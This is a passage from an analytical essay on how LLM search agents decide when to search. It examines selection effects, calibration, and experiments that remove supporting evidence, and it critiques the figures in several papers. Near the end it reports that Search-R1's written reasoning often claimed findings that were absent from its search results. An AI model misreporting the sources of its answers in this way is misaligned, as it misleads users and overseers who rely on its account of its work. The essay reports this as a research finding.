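The tool also seemed to hurt performance on easy problems, where Gemini 3's accuracy fell from 98.0% without it to 86.5% with it. Some of this drop could be a selection effect. The researchers counted a problem as easy if the model solved it in at least half of eight attempts without the tool, and they apparently reported accuracy from those same attempts. Some problems could therefore count as easy because the model got lucky, and it might do worse on them in new attempts even if the tool had no effect.

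The weak link between ability and tool use could come from the reward alone, even if models estimate their own ability accurately. If training doesn't penalize tool calls, a model may learn to make them even for problems it can solve without them.

Changing the reward did reduce overuse. When Zeng and colleagues subtracted 0.05 from the reward for each tool call in a correct answer, a 7-billion-parameter model cut its calls from 5.1 to 1.7 per problem, and its average accuracy fell by only about one point. A penalty of the same size did much more damage in Lin and colleagues' search experiment. One likely reason is that Zeng and colleagues started with a model that had already learned to use the tool. Another is that a model can often do arithmetic without a calculator, but it can't reason its way to a date it never learned.

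### What developers can set

Developers who use commercial models usually can't change the training reward, but they can override the model's choice of whether to search. According to 2025 developer documentation from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, their current models decided when to search once a developer had enabled web search. OpenAI and Anthropic also had a tool-choice setting that could require or forbid a tool call. Anthropic let developers cap the number of searches in a request, but they couldn't force a tool call while Claude's extended thinking was on.

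For its older Gemini 1.5 models, Google scored each prompt from 0 to 1 according to how much a search was likely to help, and developers set the minimum score that would trigger a search. This is close to the rule $s - m > c$, where Google estimates $s - m$ and the developer sets $c$. Google later replaced this system with a search tool that the model itself chooses whether to call.

A developer can also instruct a model when to search, although swapping OpenAI's search guidance between models changed their search counts less than changing the model did. *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested how selectively such instructions cut tool calls on 15 kinds of task, including arithmetic, factual questions and predicting what a program will print. Telling six models to use tools "only if necessary" changed almost nothing. Telling them that tools were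 expensive removed more calls from easy tasks than from hard ones, but it lowered accuracy by 6.3 points on the easy tasks and 11.1 on the hard ones.

Asking a model to reason first about whether it needed a tool helped on some easy tasks but could also sharply lower accuracy. Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy fell from 79.5% to 31.2% because it wrote that it would call a tool and then never produced a valid call.

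### Signals inside the model

Sun and colleagues then looked for a better estimate in the models' activations, the internal numbers a model computes as it processes a prompt. They trained a simple classifier to predict whether the model would fail a task without a tool, before the model wrote anything. Given one task that needed a tool and one that didn't, the classifier ranked them correctly 89% to 96% of the time, depending on the model.

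In one study, researchers predicted whether a model needed a tool and used that prediction to write the opening of its reply, such as "I can solve this directly without using a tool." The model then continued from there. This cut tool calls by 38% and lowered accuracy by 1.7 points. On a separate benchmark for search agents, the method removed up to 56% of searches without lowering accuracy.

The title of their paper overstates what this evidence shows, at least for factual questions. Their easy questions are about facts such as the capital of France, while the hard ones are about invented people and events, so no model could answer them from memory. A classifier could separate the two by detecting unfamiliar names. Real questions are harder to separate, because a model may have been trained on a lot of text about a film and still be unable to recall when it came out.

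Models seem to have an internal signal for familiar names. *Do I Know This Entity?* (2024) identified patterns of activation that indicate whether a model recognizes a person or thing well enough to recall facts about it. Strengthening one of these patterns could make the model refuse questions about familiar subjects, and strengthening another could make it invent details about unfamiliar ones. The signal therefore affects whether the model tries to answer from memory, but it reflects familiarity with the subject rather than with the particular fact.

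Cheng and colleagues used a classifier to control when small models searched, and found that a model's need for a tool is much easier to detect for arithmetic than for facts. A hard factual question may look just like an easy one, whereas a long multiplication looks difficult. Letting the classifier decide when Qwen3-8B could use a calculator cut the model's wrong decisions from 42% to 9%, a much larger improvement than for search.

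Qwen3-8B's more common error also differed between the two tasks. On arithmetic, it used the calculator unnecessarily on 38% of problems and failed to use it when needed on 3.5%. On the factual questions, it searched unnecessarily on 13% and failed to search when needed on 18%. A general tendency to overuse tools can't explain both results, and neither can simple uncertainty, because many of the wrong decisions came when the classifier's reading was strongly for or against using a tool.

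The harness may be part of the explanation. *How Do Agentic LLMs Decide to Call Tools?* (2026) traced the decision to an activation pattern that works across tools and subjects. The surrounding instructions and tool descriptions create a tendency to make a call, which the meaning of the request can then suppress. This would fit the BrowserArena results if the browsing prompt created a tendency that a trivia question wasn't enough to suppress.

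If the decision forms this early, the reasons a model gives for it may not be the real ones. In *Therefore I am. I Think*, Esakkiraja, Rajeswar and colleagues (2026) investigate whether a model settles on a tool call before it writes out its reasoning. They suppress or add the internal signal and see how the reasoning changes. The same test would be worth running on AdaSearch, because Lin and colleagues present the model's written reasoning as a way for users to understand why it did or didn't search.

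## Whether searched answers are more accurate than remembered ones

Comparing the answers an agent gave after searching with the ones it gave from memory can be a badly misleading way to check whether searching improves accuracy. It is an obvious check to run, and it requires only the traces and an answer key.

*Look It Up* (Kale, 2025) includes enough figures to show why. The paper first appeared in November 2025, but its current experiments are from August 2026. They cover GPT-5 mini, GPT-5, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, each with its developer's search tool.

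### Accuracy with search off and on

Kale used two sets of questions. The larger set has 783 questions about dated facts from before the models' training ended, such as who was president of Mozambique in 1996. Kale took them from an existing collection, TempRAGEval, and removed any that were ambiguous or needed more than one lookup. Each model answered every question once with search off and once with the option of up to two searches. In the prompt, Kale asked only for a short answer and a confidence between 0 and 1, without mentioning search.

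The other 288 questions are about facts that changed after training. Kale rewrote questions from the larger set in the present tense, so that "who was the CEO in 2021" became "who is the current CEO", and kept those whose answers had changed. The models could always search when answering these.

An answer counted as correct only if it matched an accepted answer exactly, apart from minor formatting. These are the results for the past facts:

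| Model | Search off | Search available | No search made | One search | Two searches |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 52.3% | 84.6% | 94.3% | 85.7% | 65.2% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 41.4% | 74.7% | 78.6% | 77.7% | 35.1% |
| GPT-5 | 75.5% | 90.7% | 92.4% | 85.2% | 71.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 73.1% | 86.8% | 89.1% | 84.3% | 52.2% |

The last three columns divide the answers from the run with search available by how many times the model searched. Every model was more accurate with search available than without it. Within that run, though, every model was most accurate when it didn't search and least accurate when it searched twice. Kale takes this as a sign that unnecessary searches can harm accuracy.

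### The selection effect

The models chose which questions to search on. If they searched on the questions that were harder for them, their searched answers could be less accurate than their remembered ones even if every search helped. To tell whether searching helped, we also need each model's accuracy on those same questions with search off, which Kale reports.

Claude Haiku 4.5 searched on 681 of the 783 questions and left 102 unsearched.

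| Questions | Correct with search off | Correct with search available |
|---|---|---|
| 102 that Haiku didn't search on | about 79% | about 79% |
| 681 that Haiku searched on | 36% (243) | 74% (505) |

Searching doubled Haiku's accuracy on the questions where it searched. Searched answers still look slightly worse than remembered ones in the right-hand column because Haiku already knew more of the answers to the questions it didn't search.

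This is a selection effect, a difference between searched and unsearched answers that arises because the questions differ in difficulty. Let $m$ again be accuracy from memory and $s$ accuracy after searching, with subscripts for the questions the model searched on ($S$) and those it didn't ($U$). The raw gap then has two parts:

$$s_S - m_U = (s_S - m_S) + (m_S - m_U)$$

For Haiku, this is $74 - 79 = (74 - 36) + (36 - 79)$, or $-5 = 38 - 43$. Searching raised accuracy by 38 points, and the harder questions lowered it by 43.

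Haiku is the best model for this check because its figures are consistent with one another, unlike those for GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. In Kale's table of outcomes, GPT-5 searched on 655 questions, 237 of which it answered correctly with search off. Even if it also answered all 128 questions it didn't search on correctly, its accuracy with search off would be 47%, not the 75.5% in the table above. The same calculation gives Sonnet at most 52%, compared with a reported 73.1%. GPT-5 mini's figures are consistent for search off, but its outcomes with search on give an accuracy of about 80% instead of 84.6%.

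The selection effect also makes it hard to interpret the high scores that Amani and colleagues found for prompts on which chatbots didn't search. It affects comparisons by number of searches too. Haiku was right on 78% of the questions where it searched once and 35% of the 57 where it searched twice, but it probably searched again because the first search hadn't settled the answer. *TimeSeek* (2026), a study of AI forecasting, found that Claude's forecasts were best when it made four to seven searches, but cautions that the number of searches may reflect how hard the question was.

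Kale recommends allowing only one search for stable facts. The figures don't support that very well, since Haiku got about 20 answers right after a second search and might have missed some of them under that limit. Stopping the model after its first search and recording its answer would show how many it would have missed.

### What searching gained and lost

Comparing each of Haiku's 681 searched questions with its earlier answer gives four outcomes:

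| | Right after searching | Wrong after searching |
|---|---|---|
| Right with search off | 210 | 33 |
| Wrong with search off | 295 | 143 |

Searching can do harm. With search, Haiku got 33 questions wrong that it had answered correctly from memory, though it gained about nine correct answers for each one it lost. Search may not have caused all 33 losses, because a model can answer the same question differently on two occasions, and exact matching can reject a correct answer with unusual wording. Running the test twice with search off would show how often answers change without it.

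Haiku corrected 67% of its wrong answers and lost 14% of its right ones. If those rates applied to any set of questions, searching would change accuracy by

$$0.67(1-m) - 0.14m$$

which is positive when $m$ is below about 0.83. On the 102 questions that Haiku left unsearched, searching would have gained only about three points, so answering them from memory was reasonable. The rates probably vary, however. A bad page seems less likely to overturn a fact the model knows well than one it half remembers, so searching may do less harm on easy questions than this formula implies.

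Haiku's main fault was searching when it didn't need to. It searched on 95% of the questions it had got wrong from memory, but also on 75% of those it had got right. Most of these extra searches added cost without changing the answer.

That cost was small by Kale's accounting. At $10 per thousand searches, Haiku's 738 searches cost $7.38 and produced 262 more correct answers overall, or about three cents per additional correct answer. This leaves out the cost of the model reading the results, which can be much larger. In *Evaluating Large Language Model Performance on International Maritime Dangerous Goods Code Compliance* (2026), looking up entries in a list of hazardous cargoes cost 538 times as much when Claude Sonnet 4.6 had search turned on.

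### Why GPT-5 mini searched on 78% of one set and 1% of another

GPT-5 mini searched on 607 of Kale's 783 past-fact questions, or about 78%. In *Confident Fools or Careful Searchers?*, it searched on 1% of the widely known questions. Neither set required information from after the model's training, so the two rates seem to conflict.

The obvious difference is how much the model already knew. Without searching, it correctly answered 52% of Kale's questions and 99% of the widely known ones. Kale calls the past-fact questions answerable without retrieval because the facts predate the end of training, but the model may never have learned some of those facts or may be unable to recall them.

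GPT-5 mini was also fairly selective about when it searched on Kale's questions. With search off, it correctly answered 40% of the questions it later searched on, compared with 94% of the rest. It searched on 97% of the questions it had answered incorrectly from memory and 60% of those it had answered correctly.

That 60% is still far above 1%, so a lack of knowledge can't be the whole explanation. Dates may explain some of the rest. All of Kale's questions refer to a time, while the widely known questions almost never do, and GPT-5 mini also searched more on news questions with a time cue. A model that has learned to search when it sees a date may do so even when the date, such as 1996, gives no reason to expect that the answer has changed.

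The widely known questions were also multiple choice, so the model only had to recognize the answer, whereas Kale's required it to produce one. Kale's prompt also asked for a confidence rating, which might encourage a model to check. The instruction against searching can't explain the 1%, since GPT-5 mini never received it. Adding dates to the widely known questions and removing the multiple-choice options would help separate these causes.

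### Facts that changed after training

On the 288 questions with new answers, every answer given without a search was wrong. This follows from how Kale chose the questions, since a model could only remember the old answer. The questions used phrases such as "currently" or "as of now", but the models still did not search on 18 to 36 of them.

| Model | Questions not searched | Accuracy of unsearched answers | Overall accuracy | Accuracy with a separate Google search |
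|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 36 | 0% | 68.4% | 87.8% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 26 | 0% | 60.8% | 85.3% |
| GPT-5 | 23 | 0% | 71.4% | 90.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 18 | 0% | 66.2% | 88.1% |

Haiku's direct answers were therefore right about 79% of the time on one set and never on the other. If we pool the two sets, its searched answers are about 72% accurate and its direct answers about 63%. In this raw comparison, searched answers are about nine points more accurate, although they were five points less accurate on the past facts alone. The reversal is due entirely to the different mix of questions.

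Published accuracy figures for searched and remembered answers are hard to interpret without knowing which questions were asked. Remembered answers would score lower on a test with more questions about current officeholders and higher on one with more questions about textbook facts.

### Why searches failed

With search available, no model got more than 71.4% of the changed facts right, so the models made most of their errors after deciding to search. Two annotators read a sample of failed searches and recorded the earliest problem that could explain each wrong answer.

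| Cause of Haiku's failed searches | Past facts | Changed facts |
|---|---|---|
| The query was incomplete or misleading | 57.8% | 39.4% |
| The query was adequate, but the sources were poor or out of date | 27.5% | 47.9% |
| The sources had the answer, but the model didn't use it correctly | 14.7% | 12.7% |

The figures for the other models are less dependable. Kale describes a sample of 150 wrong answers per model for the past facts, but GPT-5's reported accuracy leaves only 73 wrong answers in total. Its percentages for the changed facts also add up to 106.8%. The figures still follow the same general pattern, and misused evidence is the least common cause of wrong answers for every model.

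One query failed because it left out the date. When asked who ran the Open Knowledge Foundation as of 2016, a model searched for "OKF CEO" and named Renata Avila instead of Pavel Richter. For the Mozambique question, the query included the year, but the model relied on a 1975 *New York Times* article about the country's first president, Samora Machel, when the right answer was Joaquim Chissano.

A model can find the right evidence and still answer incorrectly. When asked where the latest Summer Olympics took place, one model found a Wikipedia list that included Paris in 2024 but answered Tokyo. The trace can't show whether the model misread the list or answered from memory.

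Kale also tested a simple alternative to letting the model decide whether to search. A program sent each question to Google and gave the model the titles and snippets of the top two results. The model summarized them, then answered the question using the summary. This raised accuracy on the changed facts by 19 to 25 points.

Part of the gain came from searching every time. Haiku got about 67% of the changed facts right when it searched, so searching for all of them with the same success rate would have raised its overall accuracy by about six points. The Google program raised it by 24.5 points, and the rest of that gain presumably came from better queries or better results. The program appears to have used the question itself as the query, which would prevent a model from dropping a date or shortening a name.

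This doesn't show that Google is generally better than the companies' search tools, and Kale doesn't present it as a controlled comparison. The questions also suited the program unusually well, because Kale designed them so that the answer would appear in the top one or two results of an ordinary web search.

*LIVENEWSBENCH* (Zhang, McKeown and Muresan, 2025) uses harder questions, which combine details from several articles about one recent event and typically take several searches and page visits to answer. Accuracy ranged from about 10% to 90%, depending on the model, the harness and the number of searches allowed. The measured accuracy of searched answers therefore depends on the questions as much as that of remembered answers does.

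### How much search helps on the same questions

Testing the same questions with search on and off avoids the selection effect. Accuracy gains from search vary widely across studies that do this, partly because some models have more room to improve than others.

In the hazardous cargo test, search raised GPT-5.4 Mini's accuracy from 32.2% to 81.9%, but Claude Sonnet 4.6 gained only 5.6 points. Large models already did about as well without search as GPT-5.4 Mini did with it, so they had much less room to improve.

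How much search helps also depends on the task. Zhang and colleagues cite results in which search raised GPT-5's accuracy only from 24.8% to 30.7% on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very difficult academic questions. These questions mostly test expertise and reasoning, so finding a relevant page doesn't necessarily answer them.

A report by DeepSeek, the company behind R1, gives a closed-book accuracy of 82.9% on TriviaQA. Researchers have cited this figure as a reason not to test search with a fixed set of questions. If R1 knew close to that share of the BrowserArena questions, most of its 100 searches there were for answers it already knew.

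*WildSEEK* (2026), which covered analytical questions as well as short factual ones, found no meaningful improvement in factuality from search for GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 or Claude Sonnet 4.6. Search did generally reduce other faults, such as sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). A test that scores only factual accuracy would not measure this benefit.

Search made some answers worse in *Bayesian Elicitation with LLMs* (2026), where four models made numerical estimates with and without it. The typical error rose by 140% for Claude Sonnet and 77% for Gemini Pro. GPT-5.2's error fell by about half, though this could be due to chance. The experiment is better evidence of harm than Kale's raw comparison because it used the same questions in both conditions. But it was small and preliminary, with 25 questions from each of four datasets, and estimating a number is a different task from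 finding a recorded fact. A page with a precise figure for the wrong group of people could easily make a sensible estimate less accurate.

In *TimeSeek*, search improved every model's forecasts on average but made them worse in 6 of 50 combinations of model and forecasting date.

Kale's questions all have answers, so they can't show whether search reduces accuracy on unanswerable ones. In *Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models*, search raised accuracy on answerable questions by 24.0% but lowered it on unanswerable ones by an average of 12.8%.

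### Confidence after searching

A user who can't check an answer may rely on how confident the model is. Kale found that stated confidence became a worse guide to accuracy when search was available, using two standard measures:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{b} \frac{n_b}{n}\,\bigl|\text{accuracy}_b - \text{confidence}_b\bigr|, \qquad \text{Brier} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i}(c_i - y_i)^2$$

Expected calibration error (ECE) sorts the $n$ answers into groups $b$ of similar confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy across the groups, weighted by group size $n_b$. In the Brier score, $c_i$ is the confidence in answer $i$, and $y_i$ is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. Lower values are better for both measures.

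| Model | ECE, search off | ECE, search on | Brier, search off | Brier, search on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 0.10 | 0.27 | 0.11 | 0.31 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.14 | 0.26 | 0.17 | 0.33 |
| GPT-5 | 0.10 | 0.17 | 0.15 | 0.29 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.08 | 0.21 | 0.16 | 0.41 |

Overconfidence, which Kale concludes is caused by search, can't fully explain these numbers. If a model gave 100% confidence for every answer, both measures would equal its share of wrong answers, which was 0.25 for Haiku and 0.09 for GPT-5. The Brier scores are well above that, at 0.33 and 0.29, so the models must also have given low confidence to many correct answers. Even if GPT-5 was certain of every wrong answer, its confidence in a typical correct one would have to be only about 50%. That is odd for a model that was right nine times in ten, so the calculation may contain a mistake.

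*The Confidence Dichotomy* (2026), however, found that web search made agents more overconfident, whether developers had only prompted them to search or had trained them to do it. Tools that run code made them less overconfident. The paper's explanation is that running code gives clear feedback when something is wrong, while search results are noisy and can make a wrong answer seem well supported.

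A developer could therefore turn off the search tool, ask the model how confident it is in its answer, and use that rating to decide when to search. Kale found better calibration with search off, and the model would be rating only what it remembered. Once the model has searched, Kale recommends also checking whether independent sources agree.

### What the laboratories report

AI companies publish factuality results when they release models, usually in a safety report called a system card. OpenAI's *Factuality on ChatGPT Production Traffic (Browsing Enabled)*, a chart for GPT-5, gives these error rates on real ChatGPT conversations:

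| Model | Incorrect claims | Responses with at least one major incorrect claim |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, thinking version | 4.5% | 4.8% |
| GPT-5, main version | 9.6% | 11.6% |
| o3 | 12.7% | 22.0% |
| GPT-4o | 12.9% | 20.6% |

With browsing enabled, the models could search, but they may often have answered from memory. The error rate therefore combines searched and unsearched answers, and a model could lower it by remembering more, searching more often or using pages better. The unsearched share could be large, since ChatGPT searched on only about 6% of turns in the donated chat histories.

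OpenAI's more recent system cards describe harder tests. The *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026) reports results on conversations with many factual claims, conversations where users had reported an error, and difficult medical, legal and financial questions. A model with web access checked the answers, and GPT-5.5 Instant made significantly fewer errors than its predecessor on all three sets. The *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reports slightly fewer factual errors than GPT-5.5 on user-flagged conversations, and the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports substantially fewer again. These tests compare models, so they don't isolate the effect of browsing.

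OpenAI warns that error rates on the flagged conversations are much higher than in ordinary use. Using these conversations to compare an earlier model with a new one may also put the earlier model at a disadvantage, because they were chosen for mistakes it made.

Anthropic reports that on closed-book factual questions, which test memory alone, Claude Mythos 5.1 declined to answer less often than Mythos 5 and gave both more correct and more incorrect answers, leaving its net score slightly lower. An agent built on Mythos 5.1 might therefore give more wrong answers when it doesn't search, even though it can recall more facts. How many of those wrong answers reach users depends on how often the agent searches when its memory is wrong. To measure that, a laboratory would need to run the same prompts with and without browsing and record which ones led the model to search.

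## What happens when the evidence is taken away

Running the same questions with search on and off shows how much search helps on average, but not where a particular answer came from. The agent's trace can't show that either, since an agent that opens a page naming *The Guns of Navarone* may have already known the title.

Researchers can learn more by removing every page that names the film from what the agent can reach. If the agent still names the film, it must have remembered or guessed the title. This shows that it didn't need a page to answer, but it may still have used one in the original run. A wrong answer, or no answer, is harder to interpret. The agent may never have known the title, the remaining pages may have misled it, or it may have chosen not to answer without support.

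### BrowseComp without a browser

The most drastic version of this test takes away all of the agent's tools. In *LiveBrowseComp*, Fan and colleagues (2026) did this with BrowseComp, a benchmark of 1,266 questions with short answers that are hard to find but easy to check. In one question, the agent has to identify an educational institution from clues that include a three-day event it held in 2002 and a graduation ceremony it held in 2003, which is supposed to take a lot of browsing.

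Each model attempted every question four times. The researchers scored the models by pass@4, the share of questions that a model gets right at least once in four attempts. This is more generous than ordinary accuracy. If a model has a 10% chance of being right on each independent attempt, its chance of passing the question is

$$1-(1-0.10)^4 \approx 0.34$$

Without tools, six models had a pass@4 of between 20.4% and 44.5%. MiniMax M2.5 had the highest, at 44.5%, and reached 73.0% with tools, while DeepSeek-V4-Pro went from 20.4% to 69.8%. Judged only by their scores with tools, the two look about equally good at browsing, but MiniMax could have got far more of its score from memory.

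The 44.5% overstates how often a user would get a right answer from MiniMax's memory. If MiniMax solved each of those questions on only one of its four attempts, its accuracy on a single attempt would be about 11%, which is still high for questions meant to require browsing.

### Search left on, supporting documents removed

Fan and colleagues then tested the agents on BrowseComp-Plus, a subset of BrowseComp with a fixed library of documents, each labeled by how it relates to the question. They deleted the documents that supported the answer, so the agents' search tool could return only irrelevant documents and "hard negatives", which look relevant but don't help.

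| Model | Pass@4 without tools | Pass@4 with search but no supporting documents |
|---|---|---|
| MiniMax M2.5 | 44.5% | 8.0% |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 25.5% | 2.3% |
| GLM 5.1 | 23.3% | 9.4% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 22.5% | 7.0% |
| GLM 5.0 | 21.3% | 7.4% |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 19.7% | 2.8% |
| Average | 26.1% | 6.2% |

Every model did worse with this search tool than with no tools. Fan and colleagues conclude that agents guess from memory and use search mainly to confirm the guess, so they make mistakes when the results don't confirm it. The researchers call this intrinsic knowledge dependence and argue that a robust agent would ignore the unhelpful results and keep its plausible answer. The Decoder's *AI search agents often confirm what they already know* repeats this interpretation, reporting that search pulls agents away from correct answers.

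The scores don't establish that, because they don't distinguish wrong answers from refusals. The automated judge marked each response as correct or not, so an agent that reported finding no support got the same zero as one that named the wrong institution. Fan and colleagues don't report the two outcomes separately. If agents declined on all four attempts at three quarters of the questions they could have answered from memory, the average would fall from 26.1% to about 6.5% without any right answer becoming wrong.

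The instructions made refusals more likely in the search condition. The closed-book prompt instructed models to commit to an answer and make their "best educated guess" when uncertain. The default search prompt instructed them to cross-check sources, note uncertainty and avoid "unsupported speculation". Agents that ran out of steps received a further message requesting an answer based on the information they had gathered. An agent following these instructions could reasonably have withheld a guess from memory. The two Kimi models had a different search prompt, so the default wording can't explain their results.

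The remaining documents also make the test unusually hard. A failed search on the open web may return pages that are obviously about something else, whereas this library was full of documents that looked relevant but didn't contain the answer. If the agents did give wrong answers, these documents may have misled them. That would be a weakness, but a different one from being unable to cope without confirming evidence.

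A smaller problem is that Fan and colleagues give MiniMax's baseline of 44.5% as its score on BrowseComp in one place and on BrowseComp-Plus in another, so the two columns may not cover exactly the same questions. The drops are too large for this to matter much. A repeat of the test should use the same prompt for both conditions and count right answers, wrong answers and refusals separately. It should also include a condition with an empty library, to show how much of the drop comes from the hard negatives.

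### When the search tool reports that it found nothing

Chandradevan, Ghosh and Selvendran (2026), in *Search Engines Never Say No*, did count these outcomes separately. They gave agents 257 questions from Natural Questions, a set of real Google queries, and 300 from HotpotQA, along with a search tool for 21 million Wikipedia passages. In one condition, they deleted the articles that supported the answer and any other passage that contained it. They later scanned all 266,969 passages that the agents had seen in this condition and found no accepted answer in any of them, so a right answer could only have come from the model.

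An ordinary search tool returns its best matches even when none of them is any good. Chandradevan and colleagues compared this with a tool that instead returned a short message that it had found no reliable results and that the index might not contain the information. Each cell below gives the result with ordinary search, then the result with this message, both averaged over the two question sets.

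| Agent | Declined to answer | Wrong | Right from memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 14% → 94% | 82% → 5% | 4% → 1% |
| Qwen3-32B | 31% → 100% | 62% → 0% | 5% → 0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 28% → 57% | 50% → 26% | 12% → 11% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 2% → 3% | 41% → 40% | 32% → 33% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 1% → 4% | 51% → 47% | 41% → 45% |
| Search-R1 | 0% → 1% | 96% → 94% | 4% → 5% |

The rows don't always add up to 100% because some runs ended without a final answer, including about a quarter of Sonnet's.

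The two Qwen models declined to answer 23% of the time on average with ordinary search and 97% with the message. They missed few right answers by declining, because they could answer few of the questions from memory. Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5 could answer many more from memory and mostly did so despite the message. Their traces contain searches and their answers are often right, but the searches contributed nothing to those answers, except perhaps by ruling out other answers.

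When Opus gave a definite answer after the message, it was right about half the time. The true figure is probably somewhat higher, because the scoring relied on matching text and could reject a correct answer with different wording. This accuracy might be enough for a user who wants a best guess, but a user who assumes the answer came from Wikipedia would trust it far too much.

Search-R1 almost never declined to answer, which fits its training, since its reward gave no credit for declining. In 72% of its wrong runs after the message, its written reasoning reported a finding that wasn't in its search results. In one run, four searches all returned the message, and the model then wrote "I found out that the father of Laertes is Polonius", which is true of the Laertes in *Hamlet*. An agent's account of where it found something therefore can't replace a check of its search results.

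Chandradevan and colleagues also tried telling the models, in the system prompt, to answer "unknown" if the search results contained no supporting evidence. With ordinary search, Sonnet and Opus then declined to answer about 17% of questions, up from about 1%. Opus's right answers fell from 41% to 26%, while its wrong answers fell only from 51% to 47%. The instruction worked better for Sonnet, whose right answers fell by about 3 points and wrong answers by about 6.

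With the same evidence missing, Opus gave over a third fewer correct answers when its prompt included one sentence about unsupported answers. The difference between the closed-book and search prompts could therefore explain a good part of the drop from 26.1% to 6.2% in Fan and colleagues' test, though the models and questions in the two tests differ too much to say how large a part.

It would be hard to make a real search engine send such a message at the right time. In this experiment, the researchers already knew which questions had no answer in the index. The best automatic detector they tried, a language model that judged the passages, sent the message at least once on 61% to 71% of the unanswerable questions for Qwen3-8B, but also on about 30% of the answerable ones. False alarms are harmful with an agent like Qwen3-32B, which usually gave up after a single search.

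### Did the agent have enough to go on?

A refusal is easier to judge if we know whether the agent could have worked out the answer. In *Demystifying Deep Search*, Song, Liu and colleagues (2026) tried to measure this with WebDetective, a set of 200 questions that agents answer using a controlled copy of Wikipedia. One question is who the father of the footballer Kane Cornes is. The researchers hid names so that the agent can't simply search for the answer and can discover each page in a chain only by opening the previous one. The chain runs from Kane to his brother Chad, then to Chad's stepmother Nicole, and then to her husband Graham.

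If an agent didn't open one of these pages, the researchers asked the model separately for the missing fact, such as the name of Kane's brother. They counted the agent's knowledge as sufficient if the pages it had opened and the facts it remembered covered the whole chain, or if another model could answer the question from the opened pages alone.

By this measure, GPT-5 had sufficient knowledge for 79% of the questions but answered only 50.5% correctly. It rarely declined to answer when its knowledge was insufficient. Song, Liu and colleagues scored refusals by combining how often a model declined when it lacked the knowledge with how often its refusals were justified. GPT-5 scored 8.9%, while Grok-4 answered the same share of questions correctly and scored 37.6%. Doubao-1.6-Flash had the best refusal score, 54.0%, but answered only 13.5% of the questions correctly. All 25 models date from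 2025, so newer ones may behave differently.

The measure misses some of what models know. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b answered 24% of the questions correctly but by this measure knew enough to answer only 16%, so at least a third of its right answers were to questions it apparently didn't know enough to answer. Some may have been guesses. But the separate questions test only the links in the chain, and a model might remember directly that Graham Cornes is Kane's father. The researchers removed questions that one large Qwen model could answer from memory, but other models may still have been able to answer some of the remaining questions that way.

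WebDetective gives some support to the idea that searching can spoil an answer. On about a third of the questions for which GPT-5 had sufficient knowledge, it failed with everything from its search in context, although it could answer from the relevant evidence alone. Across all the models, a more common failure was to give a fact when asked for it separately but not use it when answering the full question.

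### Where the queries came from

In another test on BrowseComp-Plus, with the supporting documents back in the library, Fan and colleagues traced the key information in each query to the place where it first appeared. They called a query model-originated if that place was the model's own reasoning and retrieval-originated if it was a search result. More than half of every model's queries were model-originated, and the share rose above 60% in later rounds. The agents seemed to try out their own ideas more often than they followed leads from the search results.

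They also checked what happened after a search returned a document that supported the answer. The evidence appeared in the model's reasoning or final answer within the next three rounds in only 25% to 32% of cases, depending on the model. This could understate how much evidence the agents used, because an agent might return to a document later. An agent that already believed the answer might also read a confirming page and write nothing about it.

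A model-originated query may draw on what the agent has just read as well as on memory. For example, an agent may read that a company is based in Canada, reason that a particular public register should list it, and search for that register. The idea first appears in the model's reasoning, but the page prompted it. Good research involves many such inferences, so a high share of model-originated queries isn't a fault in itself.

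Amani and colleagues found what looks like the opposite in the donated chat histories. They traced the terms in each query, and only a small share came from the model's own knowledge. About 80% of the terms in first queries were in the conversation history and 30% in the user's latest message, with some in both.

Part of the explanation is the unit of measurement. In the query "Guns of Navarone Dodecanese Campaign 1961 film", leaving out "of", four of the six terms come from the user's question and two, "Guns" and "Navarone", come from the model's memory. Measured by terms, a third of the query came from memory. If we classify whole queries by their key information, this one is model-originated, because the film's title is what makes it useful.

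The tasks differ too. Someone asking a chatbot about a hotel or a product usually names it, so the chatbot can build a query from the user's words. BrowseComp questions give clues instead of a name, and an agent often has to propose a candidate before it can search for anything specific. BrowseComp runs are also usually much longer. In the chat histories, the median prompt led to between two and four queries, depending on the platform, but the share of terms from the model's own knowledge still grew as the search went on. Both studies therefore find that agents draw more on their own ideas in later queries. Amani and colleagues caution that they can't perfectly separate memory from retrieved evidence or unwritten reasoning.

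Chandradevan and colleagues found another sign of reliance on memory in the models' search queries. Their tool had to remove extra passages containing the answer in 27% to 36% of the Claude models' searches, compared with 18% to 24% of the Qwen models'. They attribute the difference to the Claude models often searching for a candidate answer from memory.

### Facts less than 90 days old

Fan and colleagues wrote 335 new questions, the LiveBrowseComp benchmark, to test search without much help from memory. Each question depends on at least one fact published in the 90 days before they built the benchmark. The facts come from databases of news, films, games, sports, earthquakes and software vulnerabilities, and the researchers left out famous events. They also dropped any question that one of three testers could solve within half an hour.

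Without tools, every model got less than 2% of these questions right. With search, accuracy averaged over four attempts was also far lower than on BrowseComp.

| Model | BrowseComp | LiveBrowseComp | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seed 2.0 | 77.3% | 41.5% | 35.8 |
| GPT-5.4 | 72.1% | 43.2% | 28.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 69.3% | 41.4% | 27.9 |
| GLM 5.1 | 68.0% | 33.9% | 34.1 |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 60.4% | 28.0% | 32.4 |
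| DeepSeek v3.2 | 51.4% | 37.6% | 13.8 |

Fan and colleagues summarize the drop as roughly 25 to 40 points. In their scores, however, it ranges from about 14 to 36 points across all 11 models, with nine between 27 and 36.

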